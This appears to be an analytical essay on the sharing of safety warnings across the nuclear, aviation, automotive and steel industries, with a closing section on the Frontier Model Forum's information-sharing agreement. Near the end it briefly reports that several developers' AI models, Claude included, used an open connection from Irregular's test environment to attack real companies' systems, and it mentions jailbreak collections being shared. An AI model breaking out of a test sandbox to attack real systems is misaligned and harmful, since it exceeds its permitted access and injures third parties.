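The Kemeny Commission recommended systematically collecting and analysing operating experience from every plant, and sending the results to everyone affected over a fast network. The industry had started to organise before the Commission published. In December 1979 the utilities opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, under a retired vice admiral, Eugene Wilkinson. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined. They had a strong motive, since a serious accident at any plant could lead the public or the government to close them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

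INPO's staff read the incident reports that utilities have to file with the NRC, along with reports from manufacturers and foreign plants. They pick out the incidents that could matter elsewhere, investigate the causes and send an account to all members. For the most serious incidents, INPO issues a separate type of report with recommendations that every member has to consider and answer. Its inspectors visit each plant every couple of years and check what the plant has done about the recommendations.

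This means the decision to warn no longer belongs to the company that sold the equipment. INPO can write to a manufacturer's customers without waiting for the manufacturer's departments to agree, and it has no sales to protect. A reader who saw reports of all nine stuck relief valves would also have been more likely to notice the pattern than engineers who dealt with them one at a time.

INPO might not have caught the problem at Davis-Besse from the paperwork alone. Toledo Edison reported that a valve was missing a relay and that the operators had acted properly. INPO would have needed someone to question whether they had, as Kelly did after visiting the plant.

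The NRC made similar changes. It set up an office to analyse operating experience across all plants and appointed Michelson as its first director.

The next serious failure to pass on a warning came to light in February 1983, when the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. The circuit breakers had not been properly maintained. Their manufacturer, Westinghouse, had sent out maintenance advice in 1974, but Salem was not using it. The NRC then told utilities to contact their main suppliers regularly to check that they had received everything, and suggested that they acknowledge technical mailings. Acknowledging a mailing takes very little effort, and without an acknowledgment the sender can't know whether the warning arrived.

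### Who may read the reports

INPO keeps its reports confidential. It gives copies to the NRC on the understanding that the NRC won't publish them without permission. INPO argues that investigators learn most when plant workers speak freely about their own and their managers' mistakes, and that workers would say less if a newspaper or an opposing lawyer could read the report. If reports were public, utilities would also have a reason to argue over every sentence before one went out, which would delay the warning to other utilities. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have accepted similar terms for sensitive material about AI.

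In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked the NRC for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information. Under a test the federal appeals court in Washington had adopted in 1974, such information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get similar information or would cause the supplier substantial competitive harm.

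After eight years of litigation, the full appeals court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The court kept the old test for information that the government requires companies to provide, but adopted an easier one for information they provide voluntarily. Under the new test, information is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not customarily release its reports, so the NRC could withhold them.

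Critical Mass had pointed out that the NRC could require utilities to hand over the same information. It argued that an agency and an industry could agree to call the exchange voluntary and so keep the information from the public. The majority answered that the law doesn't oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, wrote for the four dissenters that the new test left the courts with no independent check on whether a company's custom of secrecy was reasonable.

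Her objection is partly justified in INPO's case. People who live near a reactor can read the public incident reports that utilities file with the NRC. But they can't find out whether the plant has acted on INPO's recommendations, or whether the NRC is relying on INPO to deal with a problem that the NRC would otherwise pursue itself. In 1993 Public Citizen compared leaked INPO assessments with the NRC's public ones and reported that the NRC's left out many of the problems INPO had found.

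INPO's argument about candour is still convincing for interviews with workers, but it is weaker for recommendations. INPO could publish a list of what it had asked plants to change, and how many had complied, without repeating anything a worker had told it. This might embarrass some utilities, but that can be useful. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania privately for years with little result. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January INPO sent the company's directors a harsh letter, which became public, and the company soon replaced its top managers.

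In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the 1974 test and decided that a company does not have to show competitive harm, even for information it had to provide. The information is confidential at least where the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

### Whether plants became safer

By the industry's own figures, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. These shutdowns are a fair but indirect measure of safety, because each one tests the emergency equipment and the operators. Plants also became more reliable, producing about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Paul David and two other economists confirmed in *Learning by Accident?* (1996) that the risk of unplanned outages fell after Three Mile Island.

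INPO deserves some of the credit, but nobody knows how much, because it covered every plant from the start and left no American reactors to compare against. In the same few years, the NRC also required better simulators, new emergency procedures, instruments that show how close the water is to boiling, and a reliable indicator of whether the relief valve is open. With that indicator, the operators at Three Mile Island would probably have closed the block valve early even if nobody had told them about Davis-Besse.

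Later changes in ownership complicate the figures too. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that plants produced about 10% more electricity after deregulation and mergers, mostly because they were out of service for less time. Serious accidents are too rare to provide a better measure. The United States has had no other accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, but it also had none in the years before 1979, when Babcock & Wilcox's relief valves were sticking open and its customers heard nothing about it.

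A plant can also receive a warning and not act on it. In 1988 the NRC wrote to every utility with this general type of reactor about leaking cooling water, which contains boric acid and can eat through ordinary steel. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had dissolved a hole about six inches deep in the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure.

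## Aircraft doors and car parts: repairs made without a report

On June 12, 1972, a DC-10 airliner flown by American Airlines lost its rear cargo door near Windsor, Ontario. Unlike Babcock & Wilcox, which never sent out its reactor fix, the DC-10's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had written to airlines by July 3 about how to modify the door. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can order airlines to repair or ground their aircraft, left the matter to the company. In March 1974, another DC-10 lost its rear cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

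### The DC-10 cargo door

Many aircraft doors work like plugs, so the air pressure inside holds them shut. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outward, so their latches had to hold them against the pressure. An electric motor turned hooks around bars in the door frame. A ground worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid locking pins into place and closed a small vent in the door. If the hooks hadn't closed fully, the pins were supposed to jam and leave the vent open, so that air would escape and the aircraft couldn't build up a dangerous pressure.

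But a hard enough pull on the handle could bend a rod inside the door. The handle then went down, the vent closed and the cockpit warning light went out, although the pins weren't in place. This happened on the American Airlines aircraft, and at about 11,750 feet the pressure pushed the door off. The hold lost its air at once but the cabin above it didn't, so the floor between them partly collapsed onto the cables that controlled the tail. The pilots kept enough control to land, partly by varying engine thrust, and all 67 people on board survived.

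According to a later account by the FAA, its staff had drafted an airworthiness directive, a public order that airlines must obey, but did not release it. McDonnell Douglas had proposed sending service bulletins instead, which contain a maker's advice that airlines may ignore. The encyclopedia article *DC-10 Case* attributes the FAA's consent to its dual role of ensuring safety and promoting the aviation industry. An order would have drawn attention to the door and helped Lockheed, which was selling a competing aircraft. People usually call the arrangement a gentlemen's agreement, and MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* names the two men who made it as John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, and Jackson McGowen, who ran McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division.

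FAA inspectors knew that a cargo door had blown off during tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, so the agency had less excuse to be surprised by the Windsor accident.

The company's bulletins were useful but limited. One was dated May 30, thirteen days before the Windsor accident, so McDonnell Douglas was already working on the door. Another called for a small window so ground staff could check the locking pins. McDonnell Douglas' *Service Bulletin 52-37* (1972), dated July 3, covered the door mechanism itself and included a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle. Many airlines made the changes voluntarily.

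On July 6 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't give orders, recommended that the FAA go further and require a lock that nobody could close over open latches, as well as vents to protect the floor. In October 1973 McDonnell Douglas offered airlines a lock of this kind in another bulletin. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) points out that the FAA issued its first binding order on the door only after the Paris crash.

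### Applegate's warning

Convair, a division of General Dynamics, designed and built the DC-10's fuselage and doors as a subcontractor. Fifteen days after the Windsor accident, Convair's director of product engineering, Dan Applegate, wrote to his supervisor that he expected cargo doors to come open again during the DC-10's twenty or more years of service, and that this would usually destroy the plane.

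Convair's managers reasoned that it wasn't their job to tell McDonnell Douglas and that the company surely knew about the problems already, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*. *Destination Disaster*, a 1976 book by the journalists Paul Eddy, Elaine Potter and Bruce Page, adds that a manager feared Convair might end up paying for the changes if it raised the subject, and that Convair's contract barred it from approaching the FAA directly. The memorandum became public only because relatives of the Paris victims sued.

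The managers were right that McDonnell Douglas knew the door could open. But Applegate also argued that the repairs under way were inadequate and that the floor needed to change. McDonnell Douglas and the FAA heard much the same from the NTSB within ten days, so Convair's warning would have added little. It might still have made a difference, because criticism of a door is harder to dismiss when it comes from the company that designed it.

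### The aircraft with the wrong records

The DC-10 that crashed near Paris was still in the factory when the bulletins came out. McDonnell Douglas finished it about three months later and delivered it to Turkish Airlines three months after that. The factory's records showed that workers had made all the modifications.

After the crash on March 3, 1974, French investigators examined the door, which had landed miles from the main wreckage, and found no support plate. Somebody had started the work, roughly filing one part, but had not finished it. The locking pins and the switch for the warning light were also badly adjusted. Tests showed that a worker could pull the handle down on a door in this condition without unusual force, and the man who had closed it at Orly airport noticed nothing wrong. Nobody looked at the pins through the window, which was too small for an easy check.

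The aircraft was full because of a strike at British Airways, and 216 passengers boarded at Orly alone. At Windsor the floor had been carrying far fewer people and had partly held, much as low reactor power had limited the damage at Davis-Besse. This time the floor collapsed and cut all the cables to the tail, and the aircraft hit the ground 77 seconds later.

The FAA ordered the modifications by telegram within four days. It now doubts that an order in 1972 would have prevented the crash, because the records wrongly showed the work as complete. The text of the 1974 order supports this. FAA's *AD 74-08-04* (1975) requires the modifications before the next flight "unless already accomplished", and the Turkish aircraft would have qualified for that exception according to its records.

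But the order also required a flight crew member to check every cargo door before each flight, and the FAA sent inspectors to examine the DC-10s. Either step could have exposed the badly adjusted pins. The French commission said that the bulletins had failed to properly alert those concerned, and recommended binding orders wherever safety was at serious risk, whatever the cost. That seems right, though an order's effectiveness depends on the inspection that follows it.

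Other manufacturers learned part of the lesson. In 1975 the FAA required better protection against floor collapse on all wide-body aircraft, including those of Boeing, Lockheed and Airbus. It didn't review the door locks on other aircraft until 1989, when a cargo door came off a Boeing 747 near Honolulu and nine passengers died. The NTSB partly blamed Boeing and the FAA for reacting too slowly after a door opened on another 747 in 1987.

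### Firestone tyres and the TREAD Act

The regulator at least knew about the DC-10 repair, but Ford did not tell the American car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), when it began replacing Firestone tyres free of charge in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries in August 1999. The tread could peel off at speed, and the cars, mostly Ford Explorers, then tended to roll over. Ford extended the campaign to Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela in the first half of 2000, while Americans were driving on the same types of tyre.

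The law did not require Ford to tell the regulator, since it covered only defects in vehicles and tyres sold in the United States. Ford could also argue for treating the cases separately, because drivers in the Gulf often drove fast in extreme heat on underinflated tyres. But a Ford memorandum of March 1999, which came out in the later congressional inquiry, recorded Firestone's worry that the companies would have to notify the American authorities of a campaign in Saudi Arabia because Firestone sold the same product in the United States.

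NHTSA had also missed a warning from Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, who emailed the agency in July 1998 about 21 failures of Firestone tyres. The agency opened an investigation in May 2000, after a Houston television station had reported on the crashes. Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres that August, a year after Ford started replacing them abroad. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths in the United States.

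Congress responded within three months with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which became law on November 1, 2000. A manufacturer that decides on a recall or other safety campaign abroad must now tell NHTSA within five working days if it sells the same or a substantially similar product in the United States. The act also led to "early warning" reports, in which manufacturers regularly send NHTSA figures on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. It raised the maximum civil penalty from $925,000 to $15 million.

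The rule on foreign campaigns requires a manufacturer to report once it decides to repair something, even if no one has been hurt, so the regulator learns of the defect and the fix together. Most incident reporting doesn't cover such repairs. But the manufacturer reports only to NHTSA, judges for itself what is "substantially similar", and doesn't have to tell a competitor that fits the same part.

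### The General Motors ignition switch

A company can also repair a defect without a campaign, by fitting a better part to cars it has not yet built. General Motors (GM) did this in 2006 with the ignition switch of the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. The original switch turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the running position. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags wouldn't inflate in a crash.

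GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas in March 2014 to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents. He found that GM's engineers knew about the stalling from the start but didn't regard it as a safety problem. In 2004 and 2005 they discussed possible repairs mainly in terms of cost, because they didn't realise that the same turn of the key disabled the airbags. Valukas (2014) writes in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* that one of the committees that considered such repairs included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that someone would notice when a problem in one part affected another.

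GM engineer Raymond DeGiorgio had approved the original switch although it fell far short of the company's specification. In April 2006 he approved a better one, with a stronger spring and plunger. The supplier, Delphi, had designed it five years earlier, so the change cost GM nothing, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). Delphi began making the new switch some time after June 26. DeGiorgio broke GM's rules by keeping the old part number, and he didn't tell his colleagues about the change, Insurance Journal (2014) reported.

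Engineers use part numbers to tell which version of a part a car contains, much as they use version numbers for software. Investigators usually compare cars that fail with similar cars that don't and look for what has changed. A GM investigator did this with Cobalts whose airbags had failed to inflate. He saw that the failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether somebody had changed the ignition switch, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). But the records listed the same part for every year, and DeGiorgio said in 2009 that it had not changed. The switch therefore seemed unable to explain the difference between the older and newer cars, which was GM's best clue.

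Outsiders made better progress. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash connected the switch to the airbags using a bulletin that GM had sent its dealers about cars stalling. The bulletin was advice about key rings and didn't mention airbags, but it was public, so the trooper could combine it with what he had found in the car.

The change of part came to light in 2013, when an expert working for a lawyer suing GM compared an old switch with a new one and found that they differed inside. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* describes him X-raying the two parts. GM could have done the same in 2009, when its investigator first asked the question. After the discovery, GM took ten more months to start the recall, in February 2014. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

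The shared part number also complicated the recall. GM Authority (2014) reported that dealers couldn't tell which kind of switch they had in stock. In March 2014 GM added about 824,000 American cars from the 2008 to 2011 model years to the recall. It had built them with the better switch, but about 95,000 old switches had gone out as spare parts, and a mechanic might have put one into any of those cars.

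The TREAD Act had not helped much. Its rules on campaigns cover cars already on the road, and GM had changed only the parts it put in new ones, so they did not apply. Carmakers must also report any safety defect they identify, but GM's engineers had not classified the stalling as a safety defect. NHTSA had early warning data and complaints about the airbags. One of its officials proposed an investigation in September 2007, but two months later an agency panel decided against it because it saw no clear trend.

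Valukas believes that DeGiorgio concealed the change, while DeGiorgio says that he can't remember approving it and denies wrongdoing. GM paid for Valukas's account, which puts much of the blame on one engineer, so it deserves some suspicion. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wrote in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) that Valukas had left out evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. But even if they did, the unchanged part number would still have misled the investigators.

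Nobody has established how common such changes are. In WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain*, a GM executive said that Valukas had not looked at other part numbers and that GM no longer lets one person order a part change. GM Authority describes keeping the old number after a redesign as fairly normal. Most such changes are presumably harmless, but an investigator can't assume so and has to compare the parts themselves.

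### Takata's airbags

GM confused its own investigators. Takata, a Japanese supplier that made more than a fifth of the world's airbag systems in 2015, had more than a dozen customers and misled them.

An airbag fills with gas when propellant burns inside a steel canister, the inflator. Around 2000 Takata began using ammonium nitrate as its propellant, which made inflators smaller and cheaper. Years of humidity and changing temperatures can make the propellant porous, so that it burns too fast. The canister then bursts and throws metal fragments at the people in the car.

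Takata admitted in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in January 2017, that from about 2000 to 2015 it gave carmakers false test results for its airbag inflators. It had known since about 2000 that some of the inflators burst in tests. Its executives called removing bad results "XX-ing" the data. Takata agreed to pay a $25 million fine and $975 million in restitution, with $850 million for carmakers and $125 million for injured people.

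*Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff, traces the recalls. The numbers are for the United States.

| Date | Carmakers | Size | What defined the recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Honda | 3,940 cars | Four suspect batches of propellant |
| Mid-2009 | Honda | About 440,000 cars | Propellant made on one press up to February 2001 |
| February 2010 | Honda | 379,000 cars | All driver-side propellant from that press |
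| April 2011 | Honda | 833,277 cars | About 2,400 replacement inflators that Honda couldn't trace |
| Spring 2013 | Honda, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda, BMW | About 1.9 million cars | Two production faults in passenger-side inflators |
| June 2014 | Nine carmakers | Several million cars | Mainly cars in hot, humid places |
| May 2015 | Eleven carmakers | 33.8 million inflators | Takata's acknowledgment of a wider defect |

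The total in the United States later reached about 67 million inflators.

### What the carmakers could have told each other

The first known rupture was in a BMW in Switzerland in 2003. Takata concluded that the inflator contained too much propellant and called it an isolated event. The following year an airbag burst in a Honda in Alabama, and Honda says Takata assured it this was an anomaly. No public record shows whether Takata mentioned the Swiss case. If BMW's engineers had told Honda's about the Swiss rupture, Honda would have had reason to ask why the same supplier's airbags had failed in two cars in two years. BMW didn't recall any American cars over the problem until May 2013.

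The other carmakers could have learned much more from Honda. By the end of 2011 Honda had announced four recalls of Takata airbags and widened the last one, and two drivers had died. Toyota, Nissan and Mazda could have asked Takata which of their cars contained ammonium nitrate from the same factories, or tested some old inflators from scrapyards. But Takata told NHTSA in February 2010 that it had not supplied the same or substantially similar inflators to anyone except Honda. NHTSA closed its inquiry three months later. Other carmakers that bought from Takata had no obvious reason to look further.

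Takata's statement may have been true of the exact inflators in Honda's recalls, but it gave a false impression because the propellant was the common factor. Each recall described the defect as a production fault, such as a badly set press or tablets left in damp air, which made it seem limited to certain months of output. Irregular's reference to a "single evaluation scenario" had a similar effect on anyone trying to work out who else was at risk.

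People inside Takata also disputed the limits of at least one recall. In March 2013 a director responsible for inflators was due to meet a carmaker to explain which cars a recall covered. He wrote in his private notes that the limits were based partly on a "blatant misrepresentation of the production records". He raised this with senior managers and refused to attend the meeting, so the company sent someone else. Senate Commerce Committee (2016) staff published the notes. The carmaker would have had a better list of dangerous cars if he had been free to call its engineers.

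Ford and Chrysler waited until June 2014, fourteen months after Takata had reported defects in the cars of six other companies. The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that GM, one of those six, had asked Autoliv, another airbag maker, in the late 1990s to match Takata's cheaper design. Autoliv's chemists took Takata's inflators apart, judged the ammonium nitrate in them too dangerous and refused. If the report is right, GM, a customer of both suppliers, may have known about the hazard before the first car with the new inflators was sold.

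For more than eleven years, the carmakers had each relied mainly on Takata to explain the ruptures in their own cars. In December 2014, ten of them set up a joint investigation and hired an aerospace company to do the tests. Fourteen months later, in February 2016, they announced that the ruptures came from a combination of ammonium nitrate, humidity, and problems of design and manufacture (Fortune, 2016).

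Honest test results might not have prevented the ruptures. Tests on new inflators may not show how they will perform after ten years in Florida, and Takata has maintained that the data it changed had nothing to do with the defects in the recalled inflators. An audit by Honda (2016) found more altered results but no additional hidden risk of rupture. However, the audit's first phase covered only inflators not under recall in October 2015, so it provides little evidence about the ones that had been bursting.

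The plea agreement states that carmakers with accurate data would have demanded repairs or refused the inflators. *Who Are the Victims of Takata's Fraud?*, by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that investigates vehicle defects, dismisses this as "nonsense". The consultancy has a point, since carmakers wanted cheap parts and had other reasons for concern. But a carmaker that knew inflators had burst in Takata's laboratory would surely have found it harder to accept that the one that burst in Alabama was an anomaly.

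Honda reported the Alabama case to the early warning system in 2004, among 245 reports of injuries and deaths that year. Such reports identify the part by a code, and the code for airbags doesn't distinguish one that exploded from one that failed to open. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million in penalties for failings that included not reporting 1,729 claims of death or injury since 2003. NHTSA needed complete reports and staff with the time to ask about the unusual ones.

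### Do companies learn more from voluntary recalls?

The best-known study of car recalls suggests that voluntary repairs work better than ordered ones, whereas the DC-10 agreement makes them look like a poor substitute. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee compared recalls that carmakers started themselves with those the regulator forced on them. They used the recall histories of all carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States between 1966 and 1999, and measured learning by whether a company then had fewer forced recalls.

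Voluntary recalls reduced later forced recalls more than forced recalls did. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this at least partly to companies learning less deeply when a recall is forced. This is plausible because a company arguing with a regulator has good reason to define the fault narrowly, repair it and stop looking. The effect also differed between companies that sold a wide range of cars and those that specialised.

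Forced recalls are an imperfect measure of learning. A company that recalls cars early leaves the regulator fewer defects to find, so its forced recalls could fall even if its engineers learned nothing and its new cars were as faulty as before. Being careful may also lead a company both to make more voluntary recalls and to build better cars. The number of forced recalls depends, too, on how hard the regulator looks for defects, which changed a good deal over the 33 years.

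Haunschild and Rhee's study also doesn't support leaving repairs unreported. It examined who starts a recall, so its data can't show what happens when a company makes a repair and tells nobody. Even a voluntary recall in the United States is public, because the company notifies NHTSA and writes to the owners, and competitors can read the notice. McDonnell Douglas sent its bulletins only to airlines that flew the DC-10, and GM introduced its new switch without any notice.

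In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), Peter Madsen analysed accident records from American coal mining for 1983 to 2006. He found that mining organisations learned from other organisations' disasters, as well as their own, how to prevent future ones. This is some of the best evidence that companies can learn from accidents at other companies.

This learning is hard to separate from the work of the authorities, though. After a mine disaster, inspectors usually pay more attention to the same hazard elsewhere, and Congress or the regulator may change the rules. Other mines can become safer because an inspector required changes, even if their managers never studied the accident. Disasters are also rare, so a few large ones can strongly influence the results.

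Coal mines can also find out more about each other than carmakers can. American mines must report serious accidents to a federal agency, which investigates the fatal ones and publishes its findings. The mining companies Madsen studied could read about the accidents they learned from. Honda's engineers had no comparable report on the BMW in Switzerland, and a mining study can't show how much use they would have made of one.

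## Exchange between rivals, from steel mills to AI companies

BMW's engineers could have telephoned Honda's in 2004 to compare burst airbags. Competing companies in at least one industry routinely helped each other like this, although it may seem naive to expect it. Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988) describes a study he first published in 1987 of American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore.

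### Steel engineers and their competitors

Von Hippel chose the four largest steel companies from a list of 45 and drew six more at random, according to an earlier version of the study (von Hippel (1986), in *Cooperation Between Competing Firms*). He interviewed their managers, mostly by telephone. At all ten companies, employees regularly gave proprietary know-how to other steel companies, and some gave it to direct competitors. If only half the industry had done this, the chance that all six randomly chosen companies did would have been about 1 in 64. He then added an eleventh company, Quanex, because other managers told him it was the exception. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the minimills, but some minimills disputed this.

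A steel mill engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference, who decided on the spot whether the answer was too valuable to give away. Most of the mills' know-how consisted of small improvements that saved labour or energy. Some companies also trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Nobody kept a record of these favours, but people who received help felt obliged to return it.

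Von Hippel couldn't check what the managers told him about their own behaviour, but a larger survey gave similar results. For *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (1990), Stephan Schrader sent a questionnaire to 477 technical managers at 127 minimill and specialty steel companies in August 1987 and got 294 usable replies. Over the previous year, 83% of respondents had given technical information to someone at another steel company. Only 2% of those who received requests had never helped.

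Schrader asked half the managers about the last time they had helped another company and the other half about the last time they had refused. In 29.4% of the cases where managers had helped, the other company was probably a competitor. He inferred this from whether the two companies sold similar products to the same customers, because asking directly had put managers off in a trial run.

Managers were more likely to help if the person asking had a lot of technical knowledge, or if they expected the favour to bring useful information later. They were less likely to help a competitor, or to share information important to their own company. Neither friendship nor how much the other company needed the information made a clear difference, so a company with a dangerous problem and little to offer in return may not get an answer. But Schrader found that steel companies hardly competed on safety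 and environmental rules, maintenance and some other subjects. Managers seemed more willing to share this kind of knowledge, although the effect was statistically significant only after he had estimated some missing answers.

Both studies mainly describe replies to requests. A manager whose machine keeps jamming knows he has a problem and can ask about it. An AI developer with a defective chip or a badly sealed test environment often doesn't know, so somebody has to volunteer the warning. The steel companies also had a custom that would have slowed such a warning. An engineer who learned something from another company wasn't supposed to pass it on, although he could tell a third company whom to ask. This custom protects trade secrets, but it doesn't help a company that doesn't know it needs to ask.

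### When it pays to tell a rival

Von Hippel explains the trade with two companies that each have a piece of useful know-how the other lacks. R is what a piece of know-how is worth to a company when both have it, and ΔR is the extra the company earns when it alone has it. By trading, a company gains R from the other's know-how and loses ΔR because its own is no longer exclusive. Trading is therefore profitable if R is greater than ΔR.

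Suppose each piece of know-how saves a company $100,000 a year when both companies use it, and is worth another $30,000 a year if its competitor doesn't have it. Now suppose instead that each company has found a safety fix that removes a one in a hundred yearly chance of a $50 million accident, which makes the fix worth $500,000 a year. A company may do worse if its competitor lacks the fix, because an accident at the competitor could bring stricter rules for everyone. If that risk costs the company $50,000 a year, ΔR is minus $50,000. The table gives the yearly result for one of the two companies.

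| What happens | Cost saving | Safety fix |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies tell | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Neither tells | $130,000 | $450,000 |
| It keeps quiet and the other tells | $230,000 | $950,000 |
| It tells and the other keeps quiet | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The cost saving presents the companies with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by keeping quiet whatever the other does, but both do better if both tell than if neither does. Two companies that met only once would probably keep quiet, but companies that deal with each other for years can refuse to help anyone who never helps them. If being the only one with a saving were worth an extra $150,000, two silent companies would make $250,000 each, and trading would no longer be worthwhile.

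One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton because it alone could roll a certain steel shape. It kept the method secret for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated the sales department. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel that they normally shared most of their know-how but stopped when their companies were bidding for an important government contract, since a competitor had no time to develop the know-how itself. AI developers release new models so often that they may have a similar reason to withhold know-how most of the time.

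The safety fix poses no such dilemma, because a company does better by sharing it whatever the other company does, even if it expects no favour in return. Von Hippel's example is chemical companies that told each other about the hazards of dioxin. In other cases, though, a developer whose safeguards work better may win cautious customers, and may gain more of them when a competitor has an accident. ΔR is then positive, and the safety fix becomes more like the cost saving.

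### The cost of admitting a defect

Von Hippel's model leaves out a risk that matters a great deal for safety. An engineer who tells a competitor how to repair a dangerous fault gives away an advantage, as he would by explaining how to make a furnace more efficient, but he also reveals that his company had the fault. That information may later reach a regulator, a court or the competitor's sales staff. Convair's managers worried that they would have to pay for the DC-10 repairs if they raised the subject, and the memorandum they withheld eventually came out in a lawsuit.

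Suppose that admitting the defect costs a company $300,000 on average. If both companies in the example tell, each now ends up with $700,000, still more than the $450,000 each gets if neither does. But the dilemma returns, because a company that listens and says nothing gets $950,000, while one that tells and hears nothing back gets only $200,000. If an admission costs more than $550,000, both companies do better if neither tells, however long they expect to deal with each other.

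This helps explain why engineers might exchange tips freely and still say nothing about a serious defect. It also suggests that agreements to share safety information should concentrate on making admissions less damaging to the company that makes them. An intermediary can remove the name of the company that found the fault, and a confidentiality agreement can keep the warning away from sales staff, but neither can guarantee that a court won't order the documents released. An admission should be less damaging when the fault is in a supplier's product, because the supplier made the mistake. Even then, Anthropic couldn't fully explain the fault at Irregular without admitting that Claude had broken into real systems.

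### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In 2024 Anthropic said it had briefed competitors about a weakness common to many models before publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum says it helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that Anthropic published, and about OpenAI's threat reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued for exchanges like these because a developer could revise its safety policies after learning of a new risk elsewhere.

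The Forum then spent about a year working out with its members' lawyers and experts what they could share. All its members signed the resulting agreement in March 2025. Chris Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, who runs the Forum, named six in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories:

- weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks or training data that someone has deliberately corrupted
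- attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who is behind the attempts and how they work
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human direction

The exchange between Frontier Model Forum members covers only major risks to public safety and national security. In February 2026 the Forum said its legal and technical arrangements kept the exchange confidential, protected members' intellectual property and complied with competition law. It said members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should respond to biology and computer security requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

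The collections of jailbreaks are probably the most useful item on that list. A member can try them on its own model and quickly learn which ones work, without telling anyone the result. Members also risk little by contributing if the collection doesn't show where each jailbreak came from. They still need a way to decide which jailbreaks to address first. In November 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Forum had proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity.

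Members have also worked together against companies that copy their models through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. This can be much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. Many companies legitimately distill their own models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google believe that Chinese competitors have violated their terms of service by distilling their models. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three were using the Forum to share information that would help them detect such attempts. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while the other two and the Forum declined to comment.

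Von Hippel's model would predict this exchange. All three companies lose money to the same outsiders, none gains much by being the only one to spot them, and a company that reports being copied admits no mistake of its own. Several steel managers told Schrader that their industry had become more cooperative after foreign competitors arrived. The exchange therefore shows that the three AI companies can share sensitive information when it suits them, but it is weak evidence about whether one would warn the others of its own defect.

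### Whether the agreement covers a faulty supplier

The four developers whose models attacked real systems from Irregular's test environment are all members of the Frontier Model Forum. But the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the agreement as covering matters "unique to frontier AI", and an internet connection that should have been closed is an ordinary fault. It wasn't a weakness in the models, and nobody was trying to break into them. The models' use of the connection fits the agreement much better, since the Forum's examples of dangerous abilities include attacks on computer systems and autonomous behaviour.

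Read literally, the agreement would have let Anthropic tell the others that Claude had attacked real companies, but not necessarily which supplier's network settings to check. The settings were the more urgent part of the warning. The same problem arises with the TPU compiler, defective chips and the flaws in Artifactory, which can affect many companies that have nothing to do with AI.

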